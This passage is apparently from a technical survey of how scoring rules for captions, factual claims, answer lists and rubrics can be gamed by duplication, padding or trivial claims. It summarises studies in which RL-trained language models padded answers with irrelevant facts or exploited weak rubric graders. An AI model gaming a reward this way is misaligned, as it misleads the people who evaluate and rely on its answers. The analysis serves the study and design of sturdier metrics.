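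The last column shows a limit of MoverScore. Repeating the whole sentence leaves each word's share of the mass unchanged, so the score stays the same. Clipped precision and F1 do fall, because they use the number of words and not just the proportions. (Real embeddings depend on context and give unrelated words a similarity well above 0, so actual differences would be smaller.)

### Captions for every event in a video

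In dense video captioning, a model has to find the events in a video and describe each one. Human annotators of the ActivityNet Captions dataset wrote three or four captions per video, but some systems produced hundreds.

The official score did little to discourage repeating captions. It paired each generated caption with every reference caption whose time span overlapped enough, scored the wording of each pair with METEOR, a word-matching score that accepts synonyms, and averaged the results. A generated caption that couldn't be paired counted as a poor match, but the average did not depend on how many events the captions covered. A hundred copies of one caption therefore scored the same as a single copy. If a video's two captions scored 0.3 and 0.6, adding two more copies of the better one would raise the average from 0.45 to 0.53.

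Fujita, Hirao and colleagues (2020), in *SODA*, replaced this with a one-to-one matching that must also respect the order of events. The program works as follows:

1. Sort both lists of captions by starting time.
2. Give each possible pair a value. In the recommended version, this is the overlap in time (IoU) multiplied by the METEOR score.
3. Fill in a table whose entry for i reference captions and j generated ones is the best total that those captions can reach. Each entry is the largest of three options: skip the latest reference caption, skip the latest generated caption, or pair the two and add their value.
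4. Calculate soft F1 from the final total.

In the paper's worked example, which uses overlap alone, the best ordered matching totals 2.7 and leaves one of the four reference captions unmatched. Hungarian matching, which ignores order, would total 3.2 and match all four.

Fujita and colleagues tested the two scores on random samples of different sizes, drawn from the 228 captions that a system wrote per video. Both scores are percentages.

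| Captions kept | Old score | SODA precision | SODA recall | SODA F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth as many as in the reference | 3.78 | 5.93 | 0.84 | 1.47 |
| As many as in the reference | 4.10 | 4.02 | 4.02 | 4.02 |
| Twice as many | 4.14 | 2.87 | 5.74 | 3.83 |
| Ten times as many | 4.18 | 0.94 | 9.30 | 1.70 |
| All | 4.19 | 0.33 | 10.62 | 0.63 |

The old score barely changed with the number of captions and was highest for the full list, while SODA was highest at the correct number. SODA still penalizes moderate padding fairly lightly. Doubling the number of captions lowered F1 by only 0.19, because the matching could use the best of several attempts at the same event.

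SODA also matched human judgments more often than the old score did. When crowd workers compared the best captions from two systems on 50 videos, SODA matched their choice on 76% of the videos and the old score on 66%. When they compared captions in slightly wrong order with captions in reverse order, the figures were 94% and 72%.

Duplicating a caption can raise a system's official scores. Zhang, Song and Jin (2022), in *Unifying Event Detection and Captioning as Sequence Generation via Pre-Training*, noticed that the first caption of a video usually scored best, so they duplicated it in a random 40% of their model's outputs. The official METEOR score rose from 7.33 to 7.48 and BLEU from 1.45 to 1.57, while SODA fell from 5.29 to 5.04. The official CIDEr score also fell, so the effect depends on which measure of wording is used. Deleting every caption except the first raised METEOR further,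 to 8.52, although the remaining captions covered far fewer events.

One-to-one matching penalizes harmless splits, and people disagree about where scenes begin and end. *TimeChat-Captioner* (2026) therefore uses a version that merges generated captions when they align with the same reference scene. It never merges reference scenes, so a model can't gain by describing two of them in one caption. The method then scores the merged text against a checklist. The checklist probably wouldn't penalize a repeated sentence, so tolerating splits may also protect some duplicates.

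### Checking an answer claim by claim

Nobody can write a complete reference list of correct facts for an open question such as "Tell me about Joe Biden". FActScore (2023) instead uses a language model to split the answer into atomic claims, each stating a single fact, and checks each claim against Wikipedia. The score, called factual precision, is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports.

In effect, this is best-match precision with an encyclopedia as the reference list, and any number of claims can match the same fact. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that an answer that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times gets a perfect score. Some programs lower the scores of short answers, but repeating claims can avoid this penalty by making the answer longer.

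Repetition can also hide errors. An answer with five true claims and five false ones scores 50%. If it then states one obvious fact forty times, it scores 90%.

Core is a filter between the splitting and the checking. It selects the claims that count by solving an optimisation problem. Let xᵢ be 1 if the program keeps claim i and 0 if it drops it, and let wᵢ be the weight of the claim. The program maximises

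Σ wᵢxᵢ

under two conditions:

- If one claim entails another, meaning that the second must be true whenever the first is, the program can keep only one of them. So xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 for every such pair.
- At least a share p of the kept claims must follow from the sentences they came from, because a splitter sometimes invents claims.

The first condition removes copies and paraphrases, since they entail each other. The weights exclude trivial claims. For each topic, the user or a language model writes a few statements that are true of almost anything in it, such as "this person exists" and "this person breathes" for biographies. A claim's weight is −log P, where P is a model's estimate of the claim's probability given such a statement. With natural logarithms, the weight is 0.01 when P = 0.99 and 3.0 when P = 0.05. Subtracting a small constant makes the weight of a trivial claim negative, so the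 program drops it.

The weights also limit hedging. Suppose an answer says that a coin lands on heads and on tails, and the splitter returns this statement along with its two halves. With equal weights, the program keeps the two halves, and the answer scores 50%. With the probability weights, it keeps the whole statement because it is very improbable, and the answer scores 0 because that statement is false.

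Because Core selects the more specific claims, a small error can also lower its score sharply. One of the paper's examples has four versions of a claim about the astronaut Michael Collins, from "was a pilot" to his post on Apollo 11 in 1969. If only the year were wrong, three of the four versions would still be true, so plain factual precision would be 75%. Core would keep only the most specific version, which contains the error, and the score would be 0%.

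### Core on deliberately empty text

To test the filter, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Mistral-7B and the much weaker GPT-2, to write trivial or repetitive text, then scored that text with and without Core.

| Text | Biographies, FActScore | With Core | Medical questions, SAFE | With Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% | 83.4% | 71.3% |
| Mistral, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% | 83.6% | 4.2% |
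| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% | 87.3% | 1.8% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% | 39.5% | 0.1% |

Without the filter, GPT-2's trivial biographies scored 28 points higher than Mistral's normal ones. Adding the filter put normal text first in both tests. GPT-2 gained little from repetition, perhaps because a model has to generate at least one true fact before repeating it can raise the score.

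In another experiment, the team falsified about half of the supported claims in good biographies and then appended trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough added sentences, the altered biographies got higher FActScores than the originals, but this never happened with Core.

The filter lowered the scores of normal medical answers by 12 points. It also works less well in some subjects, such as geography, where Mistral's trivial text still scored 53.7%. The team taught these models with examples, so none of them learned to exploit the score by trial and error. A model trained to maximize its Core score might learn to produce true claims that the weighting model rates as improbable but that are of no use to a reader.

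### F1@K

Core says nothing about what an answer leaves out, so a single informative claim can score 100%. Wei and colleagues addressed omissions in 2024 with F1@K, which they published together with SAFE, a program that checks claims against web search results. F1@K assumes that a reader wants K supported facts. If an answer has s supported claims and u unsupported ones, then

precision = s/(s + u) and recall = min(s/K, 1).

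While s is below K, the harmonic mean of precision and recall simplifies to 2s/(s + u + K). This is ordinary F1 with K in place of the length of the reference list, so a claim is worth adding if its chance of being true is more than half the current score. Once s reaches K, recall can't rise further, and a claim is worth adding only if it is more likely to be true than the average claim so far.

With K = 64, an answer with ten true claims and no false ones scores 20/74, or 0.27. But recall counts supported claims without checking that they are different, so if the program doesn't remove duplicates, the model can restate the ten claims until there are 64 and score 1.0.

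The result also depends on how finely the program splits the answer. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, compared several splitters across six test settings. FActScore's splitter produced 23 claims on average and DyDecomp produced fewer than two, so a fixed K sets a different standard for each splitter. VeriScore, which came out after SAFE, uses a similar recall, with K set to the median number of claims for each dataset. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, rejected this K as a semi-arbitrary constant that can push recall above 1, and reported the number of supported claims instead.

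### Factual precision as a reward

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO to reason before answering factual questions. They used VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and checks them with Google Search, and reduced the time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds so that it could run during training. With c supported claims out of t, their reward is

c/(t + 1) + λ log(1 + c) + μ × win.

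The first term is close to factual precision, and the second rewards detail. In the third, "win" is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one that the original model wrote, and 0 otherwise.

Each extra term is meant to discourage a shortcut. A model can raise precision by saying less, since one safe fact is easier to get right than fifty. The detail term counters this, but a model can then add true facts about something else. In an early run, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law. The comparison with the original model's answer is meant to keep such padding from raising the score.

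This table shows averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o judged the trained model better than the original model. Training used a different judge.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
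| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and comparison | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The paper warns that optimising for precision alone makes answers shorter, but its own precision-only run produced more supported claims than the original model. The "+ 1" in the first term, which prevents division by zero, may be part of the reason. It favours longer answers, since one true claim scores 1/2 and ten true claims score 10/11. Answers did get shorter in the supervised stage before reinforcement learning. The team trained on the most precise of ten answers to each question, and the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

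Irrelevant facts were the bigger problem. Under the first term, which measures precision, a claim is worth adding to an answer with c supported claims out of t if its chance of being true exceeds c/(t + 1). For an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, that threshold is 73%. General statements about immigration law easily exceed that threshold, while a specific detail about an obscure lawyer may not. The precision term alone therefore encourages padding with safe facts, much as FActScore does with "Biden is a human".

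At λ = 0.01, the detail term seems too small to explain the whole difference between the second and third rows of the table. For the same answer, one more supported claim adds about 0.0003 through the detail term, a twentieth of what it adds through the precision term. Some of the difference may be chance variation between training runs.

The weights explain why padding came back in the last row. Winning the comparison adds 0.1 to the reward. When λ, the weight on the detail term, is 0, a model that starts with 30 supported claims out of 40 and gives up the win has to add 25 true but irrelevant claims to gain more reward than it loses. When λ is 0.1, it needs only 14. Chen and colleagues chose the version without the detail term as their main model.

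That model's precision was 23 points higher than the original's, and it gave 23% more supported claims. The gains held up under the standard version of VeriScore, which splits and checks claims with different models from those used in training. But the team had no human fact-checkers. The reward formula also has no term for repetition, so if the splitter treats a paraphrase as a new claim, only the comparison can discourage the repetition.

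### Fixed lists and checks on each step

A reward can also measure recall against a list of facts prepared in advance. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a weighted sum of recall and precision. Recall is the share of a factual checklist that the answer covers, and precision comes from a model that estimates whether each claim is true. The checklists use verified facts that the original model could already express, so training doesn't require web searches.

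Under this formula, repeating a fact or adding a true fact about another subject can't raise recall, but either can raise precision if the splitter counts it as a separate claim. A checklist therefore handles omissions better than a count of supported claims does, but it still leaves an incentive to add safe statements to an answer that contains errors.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) applies a similar check to the reasoning that comes before an answer. A program splits the reasoning into sentences, and a language model decides whether the available evidence supports each one. The reward combines these decisions with the correctness of the final answer. Summing the decisions would favour padding with more sentences, while averaging them would favour restating whatever the evidence most clearly supports.

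### Training the splitter

The program that splits answers into claims can be a trained model, and then its reward needs the same scrutiny. Magomere and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter splitter with GRPO. The reward adds three terms: one for the output format, one for helping a fact-checking model reach the right verdict on the original sentence, and one for the quality of the claims, which a language model judges with a checklist.

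The team tried two versions of the second term. The stricter one counts the sentence as true only if the fact-checker accepts every claim, so copies of an accepted claim change nothing. The softer one takes the geometric mean of the claims' probabilities and gives more reward the closer that mean is to the correct verdict, so copies can change the reward. If a true sentence yields two claims with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.50, the mean is 0.69 and the term is 0.90. Adding three more copies of the 0.95 claim raises the mean to 0.84 and the term to 0.97. For a false sentence, the same copies would lower the reward.

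The checklist covers whether each claim is verifiable, relevant, complete and faithful to the sentence, but has no item about repetition. The trained splitter nevertheless produced a moderate 8.1 claims on average. The fact-checker's verdicts had an average F1 of 71.8% with this splitter and 65.5% with FActScore's, which produced almost three times as many claims.

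## Answer lists and rubrics as rewards for language models

Many questions have several short answers, such as keywords or diagnoses. A program can often check these by comparing strings, without a second model to split the output or judge similarity. The reward then depends mainly on how the formula treats missing, wrong and repeated answers.

### Keyphrases: free guesses until the list is long enough

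Keyphrases are short phrases that name a document's main topics. *Keyphrase Generation with Fine-Grained Evaluation-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes recall and F1 as the usual rewards for models that generate them. In *Neural Keyphrase Generation via Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Rewards* (2019), Chan, Chen and colleagues combined the two because an existing model wrote too few keyphrases, 4.3 per document compared with 5.3 in the reference lists. Their reward is recall when the model's list is shorter than the reference list and F1 otherwise.

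When the two lists have the same length, F1 equals recall, so the reward doesn't jump at the switch between them. If the reference has five keyphrases and the model gives three, all correct, the reward is 0.60, whereas plain F1 would be 0.75. Adding two wrong guesses leaves the reward at 0.60 but would lower plain F1 to 0.60. The combined reward therefore encourages longer lists by giving short ones less credit than F1 does.

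From the sixth keyphrase on, the half-F1 condition applies, so a guess needs a 30% chance of being right. Dividing by the length of the longer list would also not penalize wrong guesses in the first five places, but the sixth guess would need a 60% chance.

The formula does not specify whether copies count towards the list's length. If they do, a copy has no effect on the reward in the first five places and lowers it after that. A new guess is always at least as good as a copy, because it might be right, so this reward gives the model no reason to repeat itself. If the program deletes copies before counting, they have no effect on the reward, however long the list is.

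Chan and colleagues applied the reward separately to phrases that occur in the document and phrases that don't, so a model can't make up for missing phrases of one kind by listing more of the other. After training, the models wrote more phrases that don't occur in the document, bringing the number of such phrases closer to the number in the reference lists.

### Three different answers to one question

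In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) fixed the length of the list instead. In their method, Multi-Answer RL, they tell the model to reason once and then give exactly K different answers, usually three. The reward is the number of answers that appear in the reference list. The model can't lengthen its list or leave a place empty, so on a question with one right answer, at least two of the three must be wrong.

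Without a further rule, this reward would favour repetition. Suppose three diagnoses have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of being in the reference list. Giving all three earns 1.0 on average, while giving the most likely one three times earns 1.5. The team therefore set the entire reward to zero, including credit for the other answers, if any two answers are the same after normalisation.

This rule works less well for answers that differ only on the surface. For coding tasks, the team measured variety by counting programs as different if their syntax trees differ. In one of the paper's examples, the model wrote three programs to check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. The first and third both turn the numbers into strings and compare the lengths, but the third stores the strings in variables first. All three count as different programs, although they use only two methods.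 This is less of a problem for diagnoses, because only an exact match with the reference earns credit.

The next table compares a model trained to give one answer, sampled three times, with a model trained to give three answers at once. Coverage measures how many correct answers a set contains. For the coding tasks it is a count, so it can exceed 1.

| Task | Training | Coverage | First answer correct | Tokens per set |
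|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | One answer | 0.62 | 50% | 1,191 |
| Medical diagnosis | Three answers | 0.79 | 42% | 677 |
| Trivia with missing information | One answer | 0.17 | 19% | 1,466 |
| Trivia with missing information | Three answers | 0.27 | 19% | 544 |
| Coding | One answer | 0.98 | 29% | 512 |
| Coding | Three answers | 1.35 | 49% | 235 |

Part of the improvement comes from the prompt. When the team asked the single-answer model for three different diagnoses, its coverage was 0.67, and training on sets raised this to 0.79. Asking for three diagnoses also lowered the accuracy of the single-answer model's first diagnosis from 50% to 42%. Training on sets left that figure at 42%, which matters if the user reads only the first diagnosis.

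The team also trained models to give between two and five diagnoses. In an evaluation on 5,000 questions, 78% of the diagnoses were correct when models gave two, and 62% when they gave five. That is about 1.6 and 3.1 correct diagnoses per set, so each extra diagnosis added about half a correct one on average.

### Adding a confidence to each answer

A user who gets three answers needs to know which ones to trust. In the calibrated version of Multi-Answer RL, the model gives each answer a confidence q between 0 and 1, and the reward is

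number correct − (1/K) Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²,

where cᵢ is 1 if answer i is correct and 0 otherwise. The squared error is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the model does best on average by reporting its true probability. If an answer is correct with probability p, its expected squared error is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when q = p.

Even with the penalty, the model should still give the K most probable answers, because a more probable answer always has a higher expected value when confidences are honest. If the model has no more plausible answers, it can fill the last place with a useless one at a confidence of 0, which incurs no penalty and which the user can ignore.

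The penalty doesn't deter copies either; only the uniqueness rule prevents them. Without that rule, in the example with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, listing the first diagnosis three times would earn 1.25 on average, while listing the three different diagnoses would earn 0.79.

On medical questions, the average gap between the model's confidence that at least one answer was correct and how often this was true fell from 13 percentage points to 2. It fell from 44 to 26 on coding, but only from 47 to 44 on trivia. The model's three confidences tended to add up to 1, although fewer than 30% of its sets contained the right answer. The program rejected totals above 1 on these questions, but it allowed lower totals, and training did not teach the model to report them.

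### All or nothing

When the possible answers are fixed options, a reward can require the exact set of correct options. *Entropy-Aware Reshaping of Reinforcement Signals for Multi-Answer Reasoning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions with one or more correct options. The exact set earns 1, an incomplete set with no wrong option earns −0.5, and anything else earns −1.

Suppose a model assigns probability 1 to A and B being right, 0 to D and p to C. Including C gives an average reward of 2p − 1, and leaving it out gives 1 − 1.5p. Including it is therefore better if p is above 4/7, or about 57%. Under F1, the threshold would be lower.

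The reward does not increase as an answer gets closer to the full set. If three options are right, naming one gets the same −0.5 as naming two. Once an answer contains a wrong option, adding more wrong options does not lower the reward. An unsure model may therefore do best to name only one option that it is confident is right. If a failed attempt at the full set would include a wrong option, the attempt is better than naming that one option only when its chance of success is above 25%.

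The model still learned to give complete sets. On questions about the timing and duration of events, Qwen2.5-7B gave exactly the right set 71.4% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 82.2% after GRPO. Accuracy rose to 89.2% when the team also rewarded good reasoning and gave uncertain outputs more weight in GRPO's group average and standard deviation. They did not test F1 as the reward, so it is unclear whether the all-or-nothing formula helped.

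### Matching some fields and testing the rest

String comparison is too strict for longer phrases. In a review of a bag, one annotator might mark the opinion as "feels cheap" and another as "really feels cheap". This is why *STAR-OPD* pairs items by target, aspect and sentiment alone and checks the opinion afterwards. A small difference in where the phrase starts or ends then can't cause an item to be paired differently, which could make its other fields count as wrong.

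Separating the two steps has a drawback when a review contains two similar remarks. Suppose a customer writes that a chair "looks modern" and has a "lovely colour". Both remarks have the same target, aspect and sentiment, so all four possible pairs of extracted and reference remarks have a similarity of 1. If the program happens to pair each extracted remark with the wrong reference remark, both pairs fail the opinion test and a perfect extraction scores 0. The program could avoid this by using the opinion only to break ties when it pairs the remarks.

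A small model writes its own extractions, and training pulls it towards the judgments of a larger teacher model, with more weight on extractions that earn a higher reward. The reward does not test the opinion, so the small model learns the opinion wording from the teacher.

*STAR-OPD* is one of the few papers that directly compare matching rules in training. The trained model's F1 was 0.747 with Hungarian matching in the reward and 0.735 with greedy matching. This difference is small, about the same as from removing the reward for correct formatting. Greedy matching may do worse here because similarities can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so ties are common, and breaking a tie the wrong way can leave another item without a partner.

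Hungarian matching doesn't penalize extra items in this reward. One term divides the total similarity by the number of reference items, and two others average only over matched pairs. A fourth term, meant to discourage invented targets, is the share of generated items whose target appears in the review. Suppose the reference has four items and the model generates three correct ones and one with an invented target. The fourth term is then 0.75. Adding four copies of correct items raises it to 0.875, although F1 falls from 0.75 to 0.50.

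An empty list contains no invented targets, so the team blocked a related shortcut by giving empty outputs no credit on this term. The model shows no sign of having learned to add copies. Its F1, which does penalize unmatched items, was higher than after training on the teacher's outputs alone, and the share of invented targets fell from 9.75% to 7.22%.

### NoRA: the same answers under two matching rules

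*NoRA*, the benchmark of reasonable actions in first-person video, uses best-match scoring by default because two models may describe the same action in different words or at different levels of detail. Hungarian matching lowered the scores of its 12 models by 0.046 to 0.119. These are five of the models, with their rank among the 12 in brackets.

| Model | Best-match | Hungarian | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
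| GPT-5.2 | 0.385 (1) | 0.328 (1) | 0.057 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.381 (2) | 0.299 (2) | 0.082 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.359 (3) | 0.279 (5) | 0.080 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 0.340 (4) | 0.221 (12) | 0.119 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.336 (7) | 0.290 (3) | 0.046 |

The top two models kept their ranks, but the rest changed order considerably, and the rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.55. Much of this was due to Qwen3-VL 30B, which fell from fourth to last. Without it, the correlation would be about 0.75. Many of the other models were also so close together that small differences could change their rank.

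Qwen3-VL 30B may have listed several versions of the same action, each of which best-match scoring would credit, or it may have split one action into reasonable steps. A developer can't tell which from the scores alone and would have to read the lists before deciding which ranking to trust.

### Search tasks with long answer lists

Some search benchmarks require an agent to find every item that meets a condition. *WideSearch* (2025) has 200 questions whose answers are tables, with a row for each item and a column for each fact. *DeepWideSearch* (2025) explains the three scores: F1 over individual cells, F1 over whole rows, and a success rate that counts only perfect tables. According to *Web2BigTable* (2026), the scoring program compares categories exactly, allows numbers a tolerance, normalises web addresses and has a language model judge free text.

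The three scores treat the same error differently. Suppose the correct table has ten rows and five columns. If every row has one wrong cell, cell F1 is 0.80 but row F1 is 0. If the table is correct but has one extra, invented row, both are 0.95. The success rate is 0 in both cases. An agent trained on row F1 would have to weigh the chance that a whole row is correct. If each of the five cells is independently right 90% of the time, that chance is 59%.

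*DeepSearchQA* (2026) calculates F1 over the set of distinct answers. Exact duplicates therefore don't change the score, but a judge has to recognise when two names refer to the same company. The benchmark also has a separate category for answers that contain every correct item plus some wrong ones, so developers can tell an agent that missed items from one that found them all but included extra answers.

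*DeepSearchQA* describes its F1 score as strictly penalizing agents that output many guesses. This is true of unlikely guesses, but at an F1 of 0.6, adding any guess with more than a 30% chance of being right raises the expected score.

*MExAS* (2026) avoids fuzzy matching by asking for documents from a fixed collection. Between 3.7% and 8.4% of the documents are correct answers, so an agent that returned the whole collection would have perfect recall but an F1 of 0.07 to 0.16.

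Researchers use these benchmarks to test search agents trained by reinforcement learning. *WideSeek-R1* (2026) reports all three WideSearch scores for a multi-agent system, and *FALCA* (2026) reports F1 on DeepSearchQA. These results measure the trained agents but don't show what an agent learns when the list score is its reward.

### Rubrics as reference lists

An open question, such as how to treat a rash, has too many acceptable answers to list. A developer can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria such as "lists at least three symptoms" or "advises the user to see a doctor". A language model then grades the whole answer against each criterion. The reward is usually the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria.

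This is a weighted form of recall. Each criterion is a reference item, and any part of the answer can satisfy it. Repeating a sentence does not change the score, because each criterion counts only once. Adding new text can raise the score, and lowers it only if a criterion penalizes that text.

Even a criterion that forbids errors penalizes only the first one. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight, nine that each require a particular fact and one that requires the answer to contain no false statements. A short answer with four of the facts and no errors scores 0.5. A longer version that adds three of the missing facts and five false statements scores 0.7, because the first false statement lowers the score by 0.1 and the other four have no further effect.

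*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examines what models learn from such rewards. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they trained one model with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models from different companies then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong grader agreed on 92% in both subjects.

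### What the weak grader taught

With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising after the panel's scores had stopped improving. In the medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 about halfway through training, then slipped to 0.36. The score on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, rose from 0.21 to 0.29 and ended at 0.28. With the strong grader, the HealthBench score reached 0.32 and stayed there. So the model trained with the weak grader improved at first, but much of its later reward came from the grader's mistakes.

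To measure this, the team calculated the share, by weight, of criteria the grader had just begun to mark as met that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Larger models trained with the weak grader showed a similar increase.

The team sorted about 53,000 of these mistakes by cause. In 36%, the answer met only some parts of a criterion that had several. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer implied but did not state. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on topic but didn't make the required point.

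A criterion with several parts is like a merged reference item. If it requires a treatment and the reason for it, but the grader accepts the treatment alone, the model gets full credit for doing only the easier half. The grading instructions already required every part, so stricter instructions may not be enough. Splitting the criterion in two would limit the credit for one part to that part's weight.

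The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions.

### What the strong grader did not fix

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the original medical model with the one trained under the strong grader. Judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged the answers without rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings, from 1 to 7, show why:

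| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and under 9% on errors or things it should avoid, so the model mainly learned to include more of the required content. The share it included rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of criteria about errors and unwanted content that it satisfied fell slightly, from 52% to 50%. Its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims.

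The drop in overall quality depends partly on the team's instructions to the judges, which were to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. People who want a thorough answer might be more forgiving. But all three judges gave lower ratings for factual correctness, and those are harder to dismiss.

A better grader reduced the damage. With one of the judges, overall quality fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak grader and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. The strong grader still applied a formula that barely penalized extra text.

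Several teams have tried to make rubric rewards harder to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately gave graders known biases to see when a model began to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures the gap between the training grader and a stronger one, and leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step so that the model can't adapt to a fixed set of criteria. But if the remaining criteria only reward content, extra text still isn't penalized. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training, which could address this if the repairs add penalties for errors and padding.

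### Correct answers missing from the reference

A rubric that doesn't penalize extra text also has an advantage, because the model loses no reward for making a correct point that the rubric's author didn't think of. Strict matching against an incomplete list counts such a point as an error.

Suppose a model gives an answer a 90% chance of being correct, but the reference contains only 40% of the correct answers of that kind. The answer then has a 36% chance of matching. At an F1 of 0.8, an answer needs at least a 40% chance of matching to be worth including, so the model should leave this one out. Training on this score teaches the model to predict what the annotators wrote down, which can differ from what is true.

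A medical question in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* shows how this can happen. The patient has chest pain, a fever and shortness of breath, and is coughing up blood. The model's first answer was pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, which can cause most of these symptoms. The reference lists nine diagnoses, but not pulmonary embolism, so the answer got no credit.

Sometimes the reference contains the right answer under another name. Chan and colleagues mention a document with the keyphrase "svm", where the usual evaluation marks "support vector machine" as wrong. They collected alternative names from sources such as Wikipedia and found at least one for 14.1% of the reference keyphrases in their largest dataset. Adding these names to the reference makes the matching fairer while still penalizing wrong guesses.

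Factual-claim scoring checks each claim against outside evidence instead of a reference list. The following table compares the three approaches when the score is above zero, the answer already contains some errors, and the rubric only rewards content.

| Added item | F1 against a reference list | Rubric | Share of claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, but not in the reference or rubric | Loss | Free | Gain |
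| False | Loss | Free | Loss |
| Exact copy of a correct item | Loss | Free | Gain, unless the program removes copies |

A reward can also combine a list of required points with a check on each claim, as *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* does, so that claims outside the list lower the reward only if they are false.

*NoRA* gives some idea of how much missing reference answers can affect scores. A reviewer checked 216 actions with low or middling scores for reasonable actions that the reference had left out and matches that the scoring program had missed. Correcting the scores raised action alignment (how well a model's actions fit the reference) from 0.319 to 0.360 in the affected outputs. Most of the low scores therefore had other causes, such as unreasonable or poorly supported actions.

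Three people also watched 30 clips from the benchmark and named one action for each. Their average alignment with the reference was 0.257. On a bouldering clip it was 0.090, partly because they mistook a huddle of people for a group ritual or game. The participants and the models had different instructions, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But if people's own choices score this low, training a model on the same score would push it to imitate the reference even where another action was just as reasonable.
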